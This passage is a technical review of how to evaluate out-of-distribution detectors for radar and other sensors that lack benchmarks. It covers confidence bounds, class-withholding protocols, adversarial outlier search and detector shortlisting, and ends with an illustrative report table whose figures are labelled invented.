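Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points instead of an image. In their review of 3D applications, Li and colleagues explain that these clouds are sparse, incomplete and uneven in density, which makes it harder to draw a boundary around the known data. Researchers often test detectors on point clouds by reusing large driving datasets such as SemanticKITTI and nuScenes. The review's table of 21 evaluation datasets includes one radar dataset, SAMPLE, and one with infrared images, for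 industrial inspection. It lists no sonar data, which suggests that no sonar benchmark is in common use, though researchers may still have tested detectors on sonar.

### Photographs and target sensors in the same study

Testing whether a ranking of detectors transfers from photographs to another sensor requires running the same detectors on both, preferably with similar networks. Lee and Kim compared several detectors, as did Kahya and colleagues, but both studies used only radar. Rouzoumka and colleagues tested GEPC on photographs and radar. On nine pairs of photographic datasets, its average AUROC was 90.8%, behind two rivals at 92.8%. They reported radar results only for GEPC, so it is unknown whether the rivals would also outperform it on radar.

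*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to the required comparison. They tested open-set methods on CIFAR-10 and on DSIAC, a military collection that includes infrared images of vehicles, and their own method outperformed many others on both. This is evidence that one method's advantage can persist when the sensor changes. It doesn't show whether the leading post-hoc detectors on ImageNet, such as SCALE and ASH, would rank as highly on infrared or radar.

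None of these studies compares a broad set of current detectors on both photographs and a target-recognition sensor, so the evidence that rankings on photographs transfer poorly to such sensors is indirect. Rankings changed in medical imaging and, less clearly, in satellite imaging. They also changed within MSTAR when only the withheld vehicles were different. These results make it risky to choose a detector for radar from an ImageNet leaderboard, but they don't show that the leaderboard's order would be wrong for radar.

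## How can a detector be tested for a sensor that has no benchmark?

A radar team with ten known vehicle types and no suitable benchmark has to build its own test. Images of the known vehicles are enough to check whether the detector rarely flags them as unknown. But whether the detector rarely misses unknown vehicles depends on outliers nobody has sampled yet.

### What the known vehicles can establish

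To estimate the false-alarm rate, the team fixes the threshold on one set of ID images and counts how many images in a fresh set score below it. If 50 of 1,000 do, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 3.8% to 6.5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider margin that holds whatever the error rate is. As Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025) explain in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, an error rate measured on n test inputs differs from the true rate by at most

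√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

Both calculations assume that the test images are independent and were taken in the conditions in which the detector will be used. All the MSTAR vehicles stood in one grass field, so even an unlimited number of MSTAR images could not show how often the detector would flag a T72 in snow. To measure that, the team would have to record known vehicles in snow, which is probably easier than finding unknown ones.

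The same kind of arithmetic works for misses, but only for one source at a time, meaning one kind of outlier in one setting, such as a bus at a particular airfield. Suppose the detector flags all 300 images of that bus. If its true miss rate on such images were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate for this source is below about 1%, but the result gives no such limit for a different source, such as an excavator.

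### How many sources are enough?

To make a claim about future sources, the team has to count sources instead of images. Suppose a detector passes on a source if its miss rate there is below 10%. If it would pass on only 90% of future sources, the chance of passing on 29 randomly drawn ones would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Passing on all 29 therefore supports the claim that it handles at least 90% of sources, with 95% confidence. Other targets need different numbers:

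| Share of future sources handled | Sources needed with no failures | Sources needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

Each source also needs enough images that a good detector is likely to pass. By the same formula, 29 images without a miss would show that the miss rate is below 10%. But a detector that misses 1% of images would have only a 75% chance of missing none of the 29. With 300 images per source, the team could allow 20 misses and still conclude that the rate is below 10%.

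It is harder to ensure that the sources are a random sample of those the radar will encounter, because nobody has a list to sample from. Even if OpenOOD's five ImageNet outlier datasets were a random sample, passing on all five would show only that a detector handles at least 55% of sources. Withholding each MSTAR vehicle in turn gives ten tests, and passing them all would raise the figure to 74%. However, the ten vehicles were recorded in the same field with the same radar, so they are not independent draws from future conditions.

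Even a large test set can be misleading if its samples come from familiar sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts, using the internal activations of a language model. One classifier had an AUROC of 99.7% on held-out prompts from the training datasets, but 91.2% on entire datasets left out of training. Testing on more prompts from the training datasets would have made the 99.7% figure more precise, but would not have brought it closer to 91.2%.

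### Withholding classes in rotation

The cheapest source of outliers is the training data, because the team can withhold a different group of vehicle types each time. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues turn this into a standard procedure called DCV-ROOD:

1. Divide the images of each known class among several folds, so that every fold has the same mix of known classes.
2. Divide the outlier classes among the folds, keeping all images of a class together.
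3. Train on the known classes in all folds but one. A detector that needs example outliers can also use the outlier classes in those folds.
4. Test on the remaining fold, then repeat until every fold has served as the test.

When classes fall into families, the procedure withholds some classes from each family. A radar version might withhold the T72 but keep the T62, so that the unknown vehicles include one from the same family as a known vehicle. Withholding both tanks and keeping only wheeled vehicles would probably make the test too easy.

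Urrea-Castaño and colleagues tested DCV-ROOD with eight detectors on 11 pairs of image datasets, with and without Outlier Exposure. As a reference, they averaged the results of 100 random splits. When the reference showed a significant difference between two detectors, an average of 8.0 to 9.9 out of ten DCV-ROOD runs also found it, depending on the metric and the significance level. When the reference showed no significant difference, between 0.5 and 2.1 runs out of ten reported one.

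The reference used the same datasets, so this agreement shows that a few well-chosen splits can replace 100 random ones. It doesn't show that the results hold for a new source. The published results also reveal a weakness in step 3. The next table shows the share of outliers that the Mahalanobis detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of ID images:

| ID data | Outliers | Without Outlier Exposure | With Outlier Exposure |
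|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 46% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 19% | 100% |
| Part of CIFAR-100 | Withheld CIFAR-100 classes | 40% | 41% |

In every row, the outliers used in training excluded the test classes. Training on other outlier classes made detection almost perfect when the outliers came from a different dataset than the in-distribution data, but barely helped when they came from the same one. The most likely explanation is that the network learned to recognise the other dataset. DCV-ROOD keeps classes separate between training and testing, but not datasets, so a detector trained on outliers also needs a test on held-out outlier datasets.

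*A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) addresses a similar problem in EEG by withholding each of four seizure types in turn and also testing four rare types that never appear in training. A detector might flag a brain recording because the patient is new, even if it can't recognise a new type of seizure. For the withheld types, the protocol reports separate results for patients who did and did not appear in training. A radar team could likewise report separate results for familiar and new sites.

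Results also need to be reported separately for each withheld class, because an average would hide how detection varies between them. In tests on human activity recognition, *Hi-OSCAR* (2025) examined three withheld activities, and each was the hardest to detect for at least one method. In Lee and Kim's radar tests, swapping the known and unknown vehicles halved the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC.

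The meaning of a withheld class depends on the application. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) uses the method for brain-computer interfaces, where the withheld class represents a user doing something other than the expected task. For a radar, it represents a new vehicle at a familiar site. Each round tests a classifier with fewer classes than the one the team will deploy, which may change how the detectors compare.

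### Searching for hard outliers

Another option is to generate outliers and search for ones that the detector accepts. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) starts with an existing outlier dataset and searches variations on it. Some variations rotate, shift, stretch and skew each image, and others change its colours. A third kind uses StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on the outlier dataset, to produce new images of the same kind.

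The search takes small random steps through these variations. It always accepts a step that raises the detector's score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, which helps it avoid getting stuck. After 2,000 steps, it keeps the image that looked most in-distribution to the detector. Yoon and colleagues ran 5,000 such searches for each detector and type of variation, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the starting outliers. The table shows AUROC for four of the detectors:

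| Detector | Original outliers | Worst shapes | Worst colours | Worst generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| SNGP | 99.4% | 76.1% | 89.2% | 48.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | 99.7% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

The four detectors are almost impossible to rank on the original test, but they differ widely after the search. CSI learns features without class labels and combines several scores. Its advantage may not be general, because its training included transformations similar to some in the test. When the starting outliers were photographs of faces, CSI's AUROC on the worst generated images fell to 48%, below the 74% for Outlier Exposure.

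These figures come from a search for each detector's worst images, so they do not estimate how often it would miss in use. If a detector missed one variation in 100, 2,000 independent tries would almost certainly find a miss. The search's steps are not independent, but taking many of them can likewise find a rare miss. The search is more useful for finding weaknesses, such as the Mahalanobis detector's tendency to accept pink and cyan images. Yoon and colleagues also found that the worst images for one detector often caused misses in detectors of a similar design but not in very different ones, so each design needs its own search.

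A radar version would need different variations. Rotating a radar image also rotates the shadow, which can then point in a direction impossible for that radar. Simulating the vehicle from another angle would avoid this, but the detector might then react to differences between simulated and real images. The generated objects also have to be outliers. A generator trained on tanks could produce something indistinguishable from a T72, which the detector would be right to accept.

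Newer generators do not remove these difficulties. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) pushes the features of training images across the boundary between two classes, uses a diffusion model to turn the results into pictures, and trains detectors on those pictures. Testing such a detector on pictures from the same generator would give it an unfair advantage. *GOOD* (2025), which also generates outliers with diffusion models, acknowledges that relying on a pretrained model may limit their variety. A model pretrained on photographs would presumably produce an even narrower range of radar images.

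### Recording outliers with the sensor

The most direct evidence comes from recording unknown vehicles with the radar itself. This shows how the actual sensor responds, without simulation, but Mondal and colleagues warn that collecting realistic outliers can be costly, sensitive or infeasible. The collection may also miss kinds of outliers that appear later.

With a limited budget, it is usually better to record more types of vehicle than more images of each type. Suppose the average miss rate is 20% and the rate varies between types with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average is about 6.4 points with 300 images of each of 10 types (3,000 images in total), but about 3.8 points with 30 images of each of 30 types (900 images). Both figures assume that the types are a random sample and that images of the same type are independent.

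The recording plan should also prevent the detector from using the ground to tell known vehicles from unknown ones. The team can park known and unknown vehicles in the same places on the same day, then repeat this at another site.

Once the radar is in use, its recordings can supply outliers, but the team has to check a random sample of all images, because checking only the flagged ones would never reveal an outlier the detector missed. If one image in 100 shows an unknown vehicle, finding 300 such images means checking about 30,000.

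### Choosing a detector from the classifier's geometry

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose a way to narrow the choice of detectors before testing. It measures how the trained classifier arranges its feature vectors and requires no outliers.

They began by comparing 22 detectors on VGG-13, a convolutional network, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, or TinyImageNet. They used CLIP to measure how far each outlier dataset was from the training data, and sorted the datasets into near, mid and far groups. They then ranked the detectors in each test and formed a top group of those that were statistically indistinguishable from the leader. This avoids picking a winner based on a tiny difference, although a tie may only mean that there were too few tests to find a difference.

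The top group varied in a fairly regular way with the network and the distance of the outliers. With VGG-13, the energy score and MaxLogit often led on near outliers, while CTM and fDBD were stronger on more distant ones. With the vision transformers, the leaders on distant outliers were mostly ViM, Residual and similar scores.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these changes to neural collapse, a pattern that tends to appear late in a classifier's training. It has four parts:

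- The feature vectors of each class bunch tightly around their average.
- The class averages spread out evenly around the overall average. With ten vehicle types, every pair would be about 96° apart.
- The weights that the classifier uses to compute each class's logit point in the same direction as that class's average.
- The classifier in effect picks the class whose average is closest to the input's feature vector.

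Few networks reach this state completely. Eight measurements on the training data show how close a network comes to the first three parts, including the spread within classes, the evenness of the lengths and angles, and the alignment of weights with averages. The alignment measure is 0 for a perfect match and 2 when the directions are unrelated. It averaged 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and 0.85 to 1.27 for the vision transformers.

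The connection with detectors makes geometric sense. The version of CTM in this study scores an input by the angle between its feature vector and the closest set of class weights. This should work well if each class is compact and its weights point towards it. If the weights point elsewhere, distance to the decision boundary, which fDBD uses, may be more informative. Detectors tended to rank similarly on networks with similar measurements, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.70, but this doesn't establish that the geometry causes the rankings.

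The predictor uses a logistic regression for each detector, which takes the eight measurements and estimates the probability that the detector belongs to the top group. Every detector with a probability of at least 50% goes on the shortlist. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fitted these regressions on VGG-13 networks and applied them unchanged to ResNet-18 networks.

They judged each shortlist by its regret, the gap in AUGRC between the best detector on the list and the best detector overall. The table gives average regret, multiplied by 1,000. The single detector in the last column is the one that did best in the same tests, so it had the benefit of hindsight:

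| Classifiers and outliers | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Best single detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| ResNet-18, mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| ResNet-18, far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |
| 47 ImageNet networks, all | 1.05 | 1.25 | 4.64 |
| Fine-tuned vision transformers, all | 3.01 | 2.08 | 7.51 |

For ResNet-18, the predicted shortlist cut regret by 55% to 80% compared with always using CTM, the best single detector. But the shortlist contained about eight detectors, and the calculation counts only the best of them. A random shortlist of the same size achieved more than half of this improvement. Random shortlists did nearly as well as predicted ones on the ImageNet networks, and better on the vision transformers.

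The engineer would still have to choose from the shortlist. In one example, the shortlist had nine detectors, including the best of all 22, so its regret was zero. Picking one of the nine at random would have given an average regret of 3.5. The method can therefore reduce the number of detectors to test, but those on the shortlist still need testing.

It is also unclear whether the method would work for radar. The classifiers all learned from photographs, and the ResNet-18 networks used the same four training datasets as the VGG-13 networks, so the test changed the network but not the type of data. The method also standardises each measurement against other networks of the same design, so a team with a single radar classifier would need to train others. *MetaOOD* (2024) selects detectors automatically using their past performance on benchmark datasets, but few such results exist for radar.

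### A report for the ten-vehicle radar

Suppose the team has chosen a detector and fixed its settings without looking at the test outliers. It sets the threshold to accept 95% of a separate set of ID images, or uses a cost-based threshold if it knows the costs of the two errors. The same threshold then applies to every row of the table below, whose numbers are invented:

| Test images | Correct response | Errors | Error rate (95% interval) | AUROC with vehicle hidden |
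|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known vehicles, training site | Accept | 52 of 1,000 | 5.2% (4.0–6.8%) | – |
| Known vehicles, new site | Accept | 180 of 300 | 60% (54–65%) | 93% |
| Bus, training site | Flag | 0 of 300 | 0% (0–1.0%) | 53% |
| Excavator, training site | Flag | 24 of 300 | 8% (5–12%) | 81% |
| Unknown tank, training site (worst source) | Flag | 132 of 300 | 44% (38–50%) | 51% |
| Unknown tank, new site | Flag | 15 of 300 | 5% (3–8%) | 94% |

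The interval for the bus is one-sided because there were no misses. All the intervals treat images as independent. With real recordings, the team should resample whole passes of the radar instead.

The average miss rate over the four outlier sources is 14%, but the rate for the unknown tank at the training site is 44%. De la Jara and colleagues point out that the average and the worst result matter for different questions about deployment, so the report needs both. The excavator's miss rate of 8% is below a 10% pass mark, but its interval extends to 12%, so the team can't yet claim a pass. The four sources contain only three kinds of unknown vehicle, far too few to support a claim about 90% of future ones.

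The last column is a background-only control, based on Shaya's finding that the ground can identify MSTAR vehicles. The team blacks out the vehicle in every image and measures how well the detector separates each row from known vehicles at the training site. Because the black square is unfamiliar, the detector may flag every masked image, so the control uses AUROC instead of the threshold. A value near 50% means the visible ground did not help the detector separate them.

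For the bus, the control is close to 50%, so the detector appears to be responding to the bus itself. For the excavator, it is 81%, perhaps because the machine had churned up the soil, so some of the detector's success may come from the ground. The detector can tell the new site from the training site with the vehicles hidden, and it flags 60% of known vehicles at the new site as unknown. The 44% miss rate at the training site is therefore a better guide to whether it can recognise an unknown tank than its apparent success at the new site.
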